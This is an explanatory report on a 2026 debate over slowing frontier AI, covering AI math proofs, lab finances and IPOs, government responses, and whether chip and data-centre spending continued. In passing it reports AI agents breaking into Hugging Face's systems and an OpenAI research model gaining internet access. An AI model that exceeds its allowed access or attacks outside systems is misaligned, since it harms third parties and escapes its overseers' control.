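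Results from October 2026 suggest that progress had not stalled by mid-September. On 26 October OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, is to solve. A computer had checked the proof step by step, and researchers posted simpler versions within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic reported its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), saying that an internal model had discovered the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

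On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and they wrote it in the language Lean. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Both labs had an interest in publicity, but their results are hard to exaggerate because outsiders can check them. The progress also began before Burry's post. By July, an AI system had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao examined the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

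Mathematics suits AI unusually well because computers can check the answers. Amodei's fear was about AI research, where the record is more mixed. On 7 October the research group Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 2%.

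That result is reasonable grounds for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people, but it doesn't support the claim that there was "nothing AI to slow down".

### How much money would a slowdown save?

The labs had an obvious financial motive to spend less. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on $10 billion of revenue, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. If a slowdown let it cut costs by a tenth without losing any sales, it would save about $2.1 billion a quarter but still lose almost $9 billion.

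Anthropic was much closer to breaking even, but its costs were rising faster than its sales. Its operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed computing power bought under short-term contracts, which cost far more than computing power under its multi-year deals. About $2 billion of the increase was a non-cash charge for a program that matches employees' donations.

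A limit on training could have eased that squeeze. Anthropic could have moved computing power from training to paying customers and let some of the expensive short-term contracts lapse.

Most of Anthropic's computing bill is much harder to cut. The company had committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the contracts can require Anthropic to pay for years, even for capacity it doesn't use. One equipment lease costs about $25 billion a year for five years.

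Anthropic's customers are much freer to leave. Usage-based sales made up 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many customers had made no long-term commitment. If slower releases drove some of them away, Anthropic's income could drop quickly while its rent stayed the same. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit. That was only about a sixth of what it had promised to spend, so it needs many more years of growth.

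A lab that cuts its research budget alone risks losing customers to rivals with better models, but if all the leading labs cut back together, each saves money and none falls behind. This is how a cartel works, and the consumers who sued the labs on 18 September made much the same accusation.

Anthropic agreed to let its outside evaluators publish their findings without its editorial control. Companies secretly fixing the pace of competition would be unlikely to allow that. Amodei's outside evaluators could still serve a cartel to some extent, because its members also need to know whether the others are cheating.

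### The advantage of being in front

There are grounds for scepticism apart from Burry and his bets. Karpf had pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later called Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Rules often favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose evaluators, safety tests and lawyers cost each lab $100 million a year. That would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but all the revenue of a young company with $100 million in sales. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting small developers.

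Even with an exemption, there is a second problem: a limit on the rate of progress can preserve the labs' current ranking. In September 2026 Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI, but its growth was slowing and a competitor was cutting prices. It had more to gain from keeping the ranking fixed than OpenAI, which was catching up.

But a freeze would protect Anthropic's lead only if it also applied to Chinese developers. They offer the cheapest alternatives to American models, so a limit only in democratic countries would expose the American labs to some of their strongest price competition.

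None of this requires anyone to lie. People find it easier to believe things that suit their employer, and Amodei could sincerely fear powerful AI while underestimating how much his plan would help Anthropic. The warnings could also be true even if they benefit the people giving them.

### Did the share listings need hype?

Anthropic had been preparing for months to sell shares to the public. On 1 June, it announced that it had confidentially sent the US securities regulator a draft of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before a listing (Anthropic, 2026). It had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*.

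The public version followed on 26 October. It promised an "age of miracles" and warned of "existential risks to society" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). The combination resembles the sales pitch that Burry had mocked. The risk section ran to about 94 pages and warned that "no single insurer" might be able to cover an AI catastrophe (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*).

These warnings are poor evidence of either hype or sincerity. US law requires companies to tell investors about important risks, and a company that omits one that later comes true can face lawsuits, so lawyers have good reason to list everything.

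The filing reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. About $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash accounting charge, mostly because Anthropic had issued notes that could convert into shares. As the company's valuation rose, so did the value of what it owed the noteholders. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the six months, helped by the timing of payments.

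The filing also weakens Burry's argument about cover. A listing forces a company to publish sales figures that it could keep mostly private otherwise. Anthropic added its third-quarter results to the prospectus on 2 November, so buyers saw the slower growth more than two weeks before the sale. If the company had wanted to hide its slowdown, postponing the listing would have made more sense.

Anthropic's IPO went ahead on schedule. The company sold its shares at $83 each, which was above the proposed range and valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The shares closed their first day, 19 November, at just over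 $97, up 17%, although the main US indexes had hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Burry was right about OpenAI's listing, which the company postponed until 2027. Altman blamed the safety concerns, but OpenAI also had ordinary commercial reasons to wait. It was losing more than $10 billion a quarter and had just reported a quarter of slow growth. It could afford to wait because private investors were offering it money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

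### Replies to the charge of hype

Amodei had answered this kind of accusation before. In November 2025 an interviewer on CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him about critics who called his warnings "safety theater" and good for business. He replied that people could already verify some of the dangers, which involved things models could do, and that the rest would depend on the future. A month earlier he had rejected the idea that Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt start-ups, saying they were among its most important customers.

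The first reply had become stronger by September 2026, because agents had broken into another company's systems and METR had investigated how they did it. The second reply is weaker, because most of the start-ups that buy Anthropic's models don't compete with it.

Another common defence is that a company about to sell shares would be foolish to frighten investors. A warning is more believable when it harms the speaker. Amodei's essay did carry risks for Anthropic, including a lawsuit, which came within a week.

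But the success of the listing suggests the warnings did Anthropic little harm with investors. In mid-October The Information's *Did Anthropic Miss Its Peak IPO Moment?* predicted that slower revenue growth would limit the company's valuation. The warnings may even have impressed some buyers, as Burry supposed. No one can tell from the share price whether they did, because revenue of $17 billion a quarter, about 12 times the figure a year earlier, was reason enough to buy.

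The age of the warnings is better evidence, because the lab leaders had no slowing AI sales to excuse when they first gave them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with Amodei as lead author, came out in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. In May 2023 he, Altman and Hassabis signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, that the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

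A sceptic can reply that only the request to slow down was new, so its timing still needs explaining. For Anthropic, the July letter largely explains the timing. Amodei signed it just after the quarter in which his company's revenue grew 144%, and after the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Its request was more modest than the one in his September essay, but the letter already contained the central idea.

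### How much of Burry's argument survives?

Burry was right that Anthropic's growth was slowing, and he wrote this before the company told its investors. He was also right that the leading labs had a financial interest in a joint slowdown, especially one that reduced the cost of competing with each other. Regulators have good reason to check whether any agreement between the labs serves that interest.

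His explanation of the labs' motives is much less convincing. It fits OpenAI badly because OpenAI's growth was recovering strongly. It fits Anthropic only if the company wanted to hide figures it was about to publish. The proofs from that autumn also contradict his claim that there was no AI progress to slow. Slower sales may have made Amodei's proposal easier for Anthropic to accept, but the July attack and the speed of technical progress better explain its timing.

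## How did President Trump and other governments respond?

President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings the day after Amodei published his essay. His opposition mattered because two of Amodei's three steps needed the government to act, by exempting the labs from antitrust law and by reaching agreements with authoritarian states.

### Trump's remarks before trading began

On Sunday 13 September, reporters at Trump's golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him about the warnings. He said "negative forces" were raising the subject and should not, but did not explain whom he meant (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a longer version of the quotation, in which he added that these people were "bringing up things that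 won't happen".

Trump left some room for safeguards, saying "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that," but he didn't name any. Stanciuc reported that Trump had dismissed fears of human extinction on 10 September, two days before the essay.

Trump's Sunday remarks were a response to the warnings. They could not have been about the selloff, because the Seoul and Tokyo exchanges did not open until 1 a.m. on Monday, Irish time. At 6:56 that morning, New York time, Fox Business published Hagstrom's *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns* (2026), in which Trump insisted that AI would bring "more good than bad". Asian shares had fallen by then, but the New York market was still two and a half hours from opening, and Hagstrom presented the remark as an answer to Amodei.

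### Trump's post on Monday

On Monday Trump took a harder line. He wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that the only control AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Scribner (2026) in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. He accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China. Walker (2026) reported in *Trump Claims the Only AI “Guardrail” Needed Is Himself*, on the left-wing site Truthout, that Trump also called people who warned of AI's harms "treasonous".

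Axios first published Scribner's article at 10:13, 43 minutes after trading began in New York, so Trump may have known that shares were falling when he wrote the post. Scribner did not quote him on share prices, and the White House did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Chip shares hardly recovered that day, so the post did little to reassure chip investors.

Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The claim had some basis, since the administration could delay a frontier model even while opposing new rules. According to Scribner, the Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration's clashes with the company had stalled the release of its Mythos model.

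### "Go ahead"

On Sunday, David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and co-chair of his council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that he supported their decision if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

Sacks was right that a single lab could slow down without permission. But Amodei wanted competitors to agree on limits, and the consumers' lawsuit later that week showed that the antitrust risk was real. Sacks's advice therefore left each lab to choose between slowing down alone and keeping up with its rivals, which was the choice that worried Amodei.

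Sacks also doubted that the lab leaders' motives were purely altruistic. Burry had accused them of hiding slow growth, whereas Sacks wrote that the companies faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack. The risk of lawsuits would give a lab a financial reason to be careful even if Congress never passed a law.

### Congress

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed a moratorium in a CNN interview on Sunday. He said "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session. NPR reported that he preferred to let technology companies take the lead in making AI safer.

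Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and like Johnson, he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. But Johnson's objection to hurried legislation also applied to Amodei's plan. As Speaker, Johnson had great influence over which bills reached a vote, so his opposition made a law unlikely before the new Congress met in January 2027.

Many Democrats wanted to act. Alarm in Congress began before the essay, with the warnings from Anthropic employees that week. One House Democrat told Axios, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency" (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). *'Hit the Brakes'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that on the day of the essay, some lawmakers went further than Amodei and called for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

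Some critics on the left thought these Democrats were overreacting. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why lawmakers should panic when they could use existing laws. They also suggested that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money. This was close to Burry's view, but unlike him, they concluded that the government should use the powers it had.

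By Tuesday 15 September, the Associated Press was describing "political intransigence in Washington" in a report that PBS News published as *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

### China

The Chinese government objected mainly to what the essay said about China. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. He asked the US government to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

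At a regular press conference on Monday, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the state-run newspaper Global Times had dismissed the essay on Sunday.

Scribner described Guo's remarks as criticism of calls to slow AI development, but Guo left more room for an agreement than Trump did, saying that all parties should work together on AI. President Xi Jinping had already called for a global framework for AI governance, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks.

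The obstacle was that Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricted China's access to chips. He thought the American lead would give democracies room to slow down. From Beijing's perspective, China would have to accept limits while it was behind, under a plan that would help keep it behind.

### What the refusals meant for investors

Without government support, the labs could still slow down voluntarily, but nobody could enforce it. A voluntary limit threatens chip demand less than an enforceable one because any company can drop it when a competitor moves ahead.

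An example with invented numbers shows how much Washington's position could matter. Suppose a binding slowdown needs both the labs' agreement and the government's consent. Investors put the chance of agreement at 50% and of consent at 40%, so the chance of both is 20%. If Trump's remarks reduce the chance of consent to 10%, the chance of a binding slowdown drops to 5%. If a binding slowdown would reduce Nvidia's value by a third, the expected loss falls from about 6.7% to about 1.7%.

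Investors sold chip shares heavily on Monday even though Trump's first dismissal was already public. They may have feared a voluntary slowdown, or expected the US government to change its position after another serious incident or the November elections. Trump's opposition may also have limited the fall, but prices cannot show how far chip shares would have dropped if he had endorsed Amodei's plan.

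The analysts who doubted that a slowdown would last relied mostly on nonpolitical arguments. Deutsche Bank came closest to a political argument when it cited competition between countries, which Trump and Johnson also gave as their reason for refusing to slow down.

### The Security Council and the summit with Xi

The United Nations Security Council discussed AI on Wednesday 23 September, nine days after the selloff. France, which held the council's presidency that month, had called the meeting. The council heard from Altman, Amodei, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the head of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

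Altman told the council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei again proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let countries assess frontier models and verify that others were complying with agreements.

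The governments were divided, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. France's foreign minister said AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, an argument close to Amodei's. Britain's foreign secretary wanted AI companies to be more transparent. China's ambassador called for international cooperation that gave equal weight to development and safety. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each country to decide its own controls.

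Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, spoke for the United States and said rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that the United States rejected international controls on AI. The United States can veto Security Council resolutions, so the council could not impose a slowdown without US consent.

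Trump was due to meet Xi the next day, and AI was on the agenda. The White House later announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that Trump had rejected calls for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, despite the progress at the summit. A hotline could help one government warn the other after something went wrong, but it would not limit how fast either country's companies improved their models.

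### The White House accord

On Tuesday 29 September, Trump brought AI executives to the White House to sign a one-page safety agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Two weeks earlier, he had said the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He also signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

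The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that these include internal monitoring, outside reviews and board oversight, but that the accord creates no legally binding rules. The accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

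The accord extended Amodei's first step, outside evaluators, to companies that had promised nothing on 12 September, including Google and Musk's xAI. It did little to advance his second step. Basu summarized its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Chip investors had little to fear from outside reviews, so this was the mildest plausible outcome for them.

### Amodei's plan for a law

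In late November Amodei turned from voluntary commitments to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a US law:

- AI companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people.
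- The law would pace the frontier more generally.

The plan would also give the government power to block risky training. Under the speed limit, a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a lab would otherwise produce such a model every six months, the wait could stretch each cycle to eight or nine months. The delay would be shorter if the lab's researchers could do useful work without the new model during the wait.

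Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

Two parts of the plan count against that charge. Companies seeking favourable regulation often ask for a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and for protection from lawsuits if they comply. Amodei wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on both points, although he considered Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". A speed limit could still favour the labs already ahead.

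### The November elections

By the time Amodei published his plan, Democrats had won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the midterm elections. They would take control in January 2027, ending Johnson's power over the House agenda. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis in the publication Transformer, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to have decided many races.

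Leading Democrats soon demanded new restrictions. On 25 November they responded to Axios's reporting on safety fears inside the labs, and one said the "flashing red lights couldn't be brighter" (Mills, 2026).

Trump could still veto a bill. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each house, which means 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would need many Republican votes to do that. Democrats could hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's signature, so closer scrutiny of the labs was much more certain in 2027 than a legal limit on their progress.

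## Why was AI capital spending expected to continue, and did it?

No law or treaty forced the labs to slow down in the autumn of 2026, and the companies that pay for data centres kept building. The four hyperscalers spent just over $210 billion between July and September, 22% more than in the previous three months, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly count of their capital spending (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their combined plans for the whole year hardly changed after the selloff, from $720 billion to $745 billion in July to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Only Microsoft cut its plan, and it blamed late deliveries.

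### Forecasts in mid-September

On 14 September, Luria and Ives both doubted that spending would fall soon, but for different reasons. Luria doubted it because no lab had announced a halt to training, so his forecast depended on what the labs did next.

Ives thought spending could continue even through a real slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic, because rivals such as Meta would need computing power to catch up. He also pointed to China, where Z.AI, one of the country's leading AI labs, had raised another $5 billion that weekend by selling new shares and convertible bonds, Roytburg reported. The sale is weak evidence of how Chinese labs responded to the warnings, because arranging one that size takes longer than a weekend. It also raised less than 1% of what the four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026.

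Chinese spending would not directly replace lost American orders for Nvidia. Nvidia's forecasts that autumn assumed no sales of data centre processors to China. Chinese labs affected American spending mainly through competition, because their progress made it harder for an American lab to justify a pause.

Contracts gave investors another reason to expect spending to last. On the afternoon of the selloff, South (2026), in *3 Cloud Giants Are Pouring Billions Into AI*, pointed out that hyperscalers commit to land, power and chips years before they earn any revenue from them. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations. These total about $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

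That is more than five times Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026, though some of the money is for energy, leases and goods for resale. A company with such contracts cannot stop spending quickly, but it can decline to sign new ones, so the contracts would delay a fall in spending more than prevent it.

Finally, demand for computing power exceeded supply. Intel's chief executive said so that week about its processors, and Nebius was raising its prices. The hyperscalers described similar demand in October. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, telling analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which would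 be about 2.25 million a year, and that customers were "gobbling it up".

### Training models and running them

Much of this demand came from people using existing models. Bernstein argued that slower model development need not reduce spending on computing. This argument depends on the difference between training a model and running it.

Training a model involves feeding it huge amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. This can take months, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Running the model, called inference, uses the parameters without changing them. Each response requires more computation, so the cost rises with every question a person asks and every task an agent carries out.

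Engineers have a rule of thumb for comparing the two. It measures text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

computing to train a model ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

computing to run it ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed for users

Running a model takes more total computing than training it did once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, that point would come after 60 trillion tokens of use.

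AI use was growing very fast. Amazon (2026) reported that the number of tokens passing through Bedrock, its service for running AI models, had risen nearly 17-fold in a year. Bedrock is only one service, but growth like that can turn a small use of computing power into the largest within a year or two.

A limit on training would leave this demand in place, and the same chips can usually be used for both training and serving customers. Suppose a lab uses 60 units of computing power for training and research and 40 for its customers. Without the limit, both uses would double in a year.

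| Invented units | Today | Next year, no limit | Next year, training frozen | Next year, training halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and research | 60 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| Serving customers | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 140 | 110 |
| New capacity needed | n/a | 100 | 40 | 10 |

Even if the lab halved its training, it would need more computing power than it has today. Chipmakers would still lose orders, because they earn their money from new capacity. In this example, freezing training cuts the lab's orders by 60%. Bernstein's argument is therefore a good reason to expect data centres to stay busy, but a weaker one to expect chip sales to keep growing as fast as investors had assumed.

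The two uses also overlap. AI systems that do research spend much of their time running models, for instance to write code or test ideas. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce many attempts at a task before the model is adjusted. Limits on the automated research that Amodei feared would therefore reduce some of the demand for running models too. Slower releases could also discourage new customers, in which case the 80 units in the table would be too high.

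### What could have stopped the spending

The main reason to doubt the forecasts was financial, and investors had worried about it well before Amodei's essay. Xu reported that in July Manish Kabra, a strategist at the bank Société Générale, told investors to judge the hyperscalers by the price of insuring their debt rather than by their earnings per share, because their AI spending was growing faster than the cash they generated. Insurance on the debt of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had reached record prices that week. UBS's wealth management arm warned that companies' investment after 2027 was hard to predict.

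The hyperscalers' free cash flow then shrank quickly. Fitzgerald calculated that the four companies together had $62.4 billion left after capital spending over the 12 months to September, compared with $150.6 billion over the 12 months to June and $209.1 billion a year earlier. Another fall as large as the latest one, about $88 billion, would take the total below zero. Only Microsoft still had positive free cash flow in the third quarter.

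A company whose capital spending exceeds the cash from its operations has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in cash over 12 months, 29% more than a year earlier, but it invested about $1.25 for every dollar they generated, leaving free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion.

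Neoclouds had less room to borrow. By mid-October, investors were worried about CoreWeave's $50 billion debt and whether higher interest rates would curb investment in AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026).

Another risk was that one large buyer would cut spending before the others. Amazon accounted for about 30% of the four hyperscalers' planned spending, so if it cut its budget by a third and no other buyer made up the difference, their total would fall by about 10%. The chip shortage that supported spending in September also protected suppliers that depended on so few customers, because other buyers would probably have bought the chips Amazon gave up. Once the shortage ended, a cut at Amazon would reduce total orders, and shareholders at the other three might demand similar cuts.

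Better software could end the shortage sooner. Meta expected to make Muse, its AI agent, more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. If the whole saving came from using less computing power, Muse could handle ten times as much work without more chips. Han Ji-young of the Korean brokerage Kiwoom Securities had raised a similar concern in July, saying low-cost Chinese models were lowering expectations of demand for computing power.

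### What the hyperscalers reported in October

The table shows the companies' third-quarter spending and the guidance, or forecasts, they gave before and after the selloff. All figures are for calendar periods, although Microsoft's financial year begins in July.

| | Spending, July to September 2026 | 2026 guidance in July | 2026 guidance in October | Guidance for 2027, given in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
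| Amazon | $78.7bn | $220bn | about $220bn | "meaningfully more" than in 2026 |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $195bn–$205bn | $195bn–$205bn | to "increase significantly" |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $175bn | about $170bn | no dollar figure |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $130bn–$145bn | $135bn–$145bn | no dollar figure |
| Total | $210.2bn | $720bn–$745bn | $720bn–$740bn | n/a |

Fitzgerald's figure for Amazon includes equipment acquired through finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. Without that equipment, Amazon spent $75.9 billion, according to 鲍 (Bao), who covered its earnings call for Wallstreetcn. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) also reports the combined guidance.

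The third-quarter total is a poor test of whether the warnings changed companies' plans. The quarter ended 16 days after the selloff, and the companies had long since ordered most of what they installed that quarter. Guidance is a better test, because the companies could have revised it after the warnings.

The companies' spending plans barely changed. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft lowered its plan by $5 billion after spending $45.2 billion in the quarter. It had forecast more than $50 billion, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*. Hood attributed the shortfall to delays in capacity that other companies were supposed to deliver. The cut roughly matches the shortfall, so Microsoft apparently expected the missing capacity to arrive after the end of the year.

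The four companies raised their combined guidance by at least $80 billion between January and July. They had not raised it further by October, when little time was left in 2026 to spend more. Their existing plans already required heavy spending in the final quarter. To reach even the bottom of their ranges, Alphabet had to spend $63 billion between October and December, 23% more than in the third quarter, and Meta had to spend about $49 billion, 41% more. Microsoft expected to spend more than $50 billion.

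None of the companies gave a figure for its 2027 spending plans, but Alphabet said it would "continue to expect" a significant increase, so it had held that view before October. Amazon linked its larger budget to its forecast that revenue from Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Jassy conceded that spreading the cost over 25 years would be more convenient, but said, "We can fund this plan."

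Analysts expected spending to keep rising in 2027. On 24 September, ten days after the selloff, the Chinese business news service Yicai reported that Morgan Stanley expected worldwide cloud capital spending of $1.2 trillion in 2027. In October, Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha, which collects analysts' forecasts, gave the same figure for technology infrastructure. That would be about 50% more than the $790 billion expected for 2026, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Fitzgerald expected spending by the four hyperscalers alone to reach $1 trillion.

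The spending figures are an imperfect measure of how much computing power the companies were adding, because higher prices can raise spending without adding computing power. 陆 (Lu) reported in Yicai that about three-quarters of Microsoft's spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, and that part of the cost reflected higher prices for memory and storage.

Meta's capital spending figures, by contrast, may leave out most of the cost of building some of the data centres it will use. It owns only 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, and will start paying to lease the buildings in 2028 and 2029.

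### Nvidia's November results

Nvidia's results are a later measure of demand, because its quarter ended on 25 October, almost six weeks after the selloff. On 17 November, Nvidia announced revenue of $115.8 billion, 20% more than in the previous quarter and 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it.

Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of that, according to secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses made up the other $47.5 billion and had grown by 195% in a year. The totals imply that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71%. Nvidia was becoming less dependent on its four or five largest customers, which reduced its risk if one of them stopped buying. But the faster-growing group includes neoclouds, whose debts worried investors most.

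Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a copy of the company's announcement. Total revenue would rise 12%, partly because the next quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13. Revenue per week would rise only 4%, from about $8.9 billion to about $9.3 billion. Nvidia also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, to fall from almost 75% to between 71% and 72%.

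The longer-term forecast was stronger. Nvidia now expected revenue to grow by about 75% in its 2028 financial year, up from the 70% forecast in August. Management attributed the change to rising demand and more support from suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Nvidia's revenue for the last three quarters of its 2027 financial year, one of which is a forecast, comes to about $342 billion, so an extra five percentage points of growth is worth at least $17 billion. Amodei's proposed slowdown would have done the most damage in the 2028 financial year.

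Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers had risen 40%, from $279 billion to $390 billion. These commitments are better evidence than its forecasts of what it expected, because Nvidia could be left paying for parts it could not sell if its customers cut their orders. Its managers evidently thought this unlikely, even after hearing the lab leaders' warnings.

### What the labs did

Shortly after the selloff, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which was close to what chip investors had feared. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and came after the research model's internet access became known. OpenAI then resumed frontier training without a live internet connection, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

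A pause of less than two weeks has almost no effect on chip orders. OpenAI rents its data centres for years at a time and generally has to pay for them whether or not it is training a model. It could also have used some of the idle chips to serve customers, whose demand was growing quickly. A pause would reduce Nvidia's orders only if it lasted long enough for OpenAI to postpone its next data centre.

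The labs kept adding computing power. Amazon listed OpenAI and Meta among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements since its previous results. Anthropic's chief executive had proposed pacing, but Nvidia said it had expanded Anthropic's access to its latest chips through cloud providers.

The labs also kept releasing models. Between its July and October results, Amazon added four Anthropic models and six OpenAI models, two of them built for cybersecurity, to Bedrock. These releases fit Luria's view that the labs were not really slowing down.

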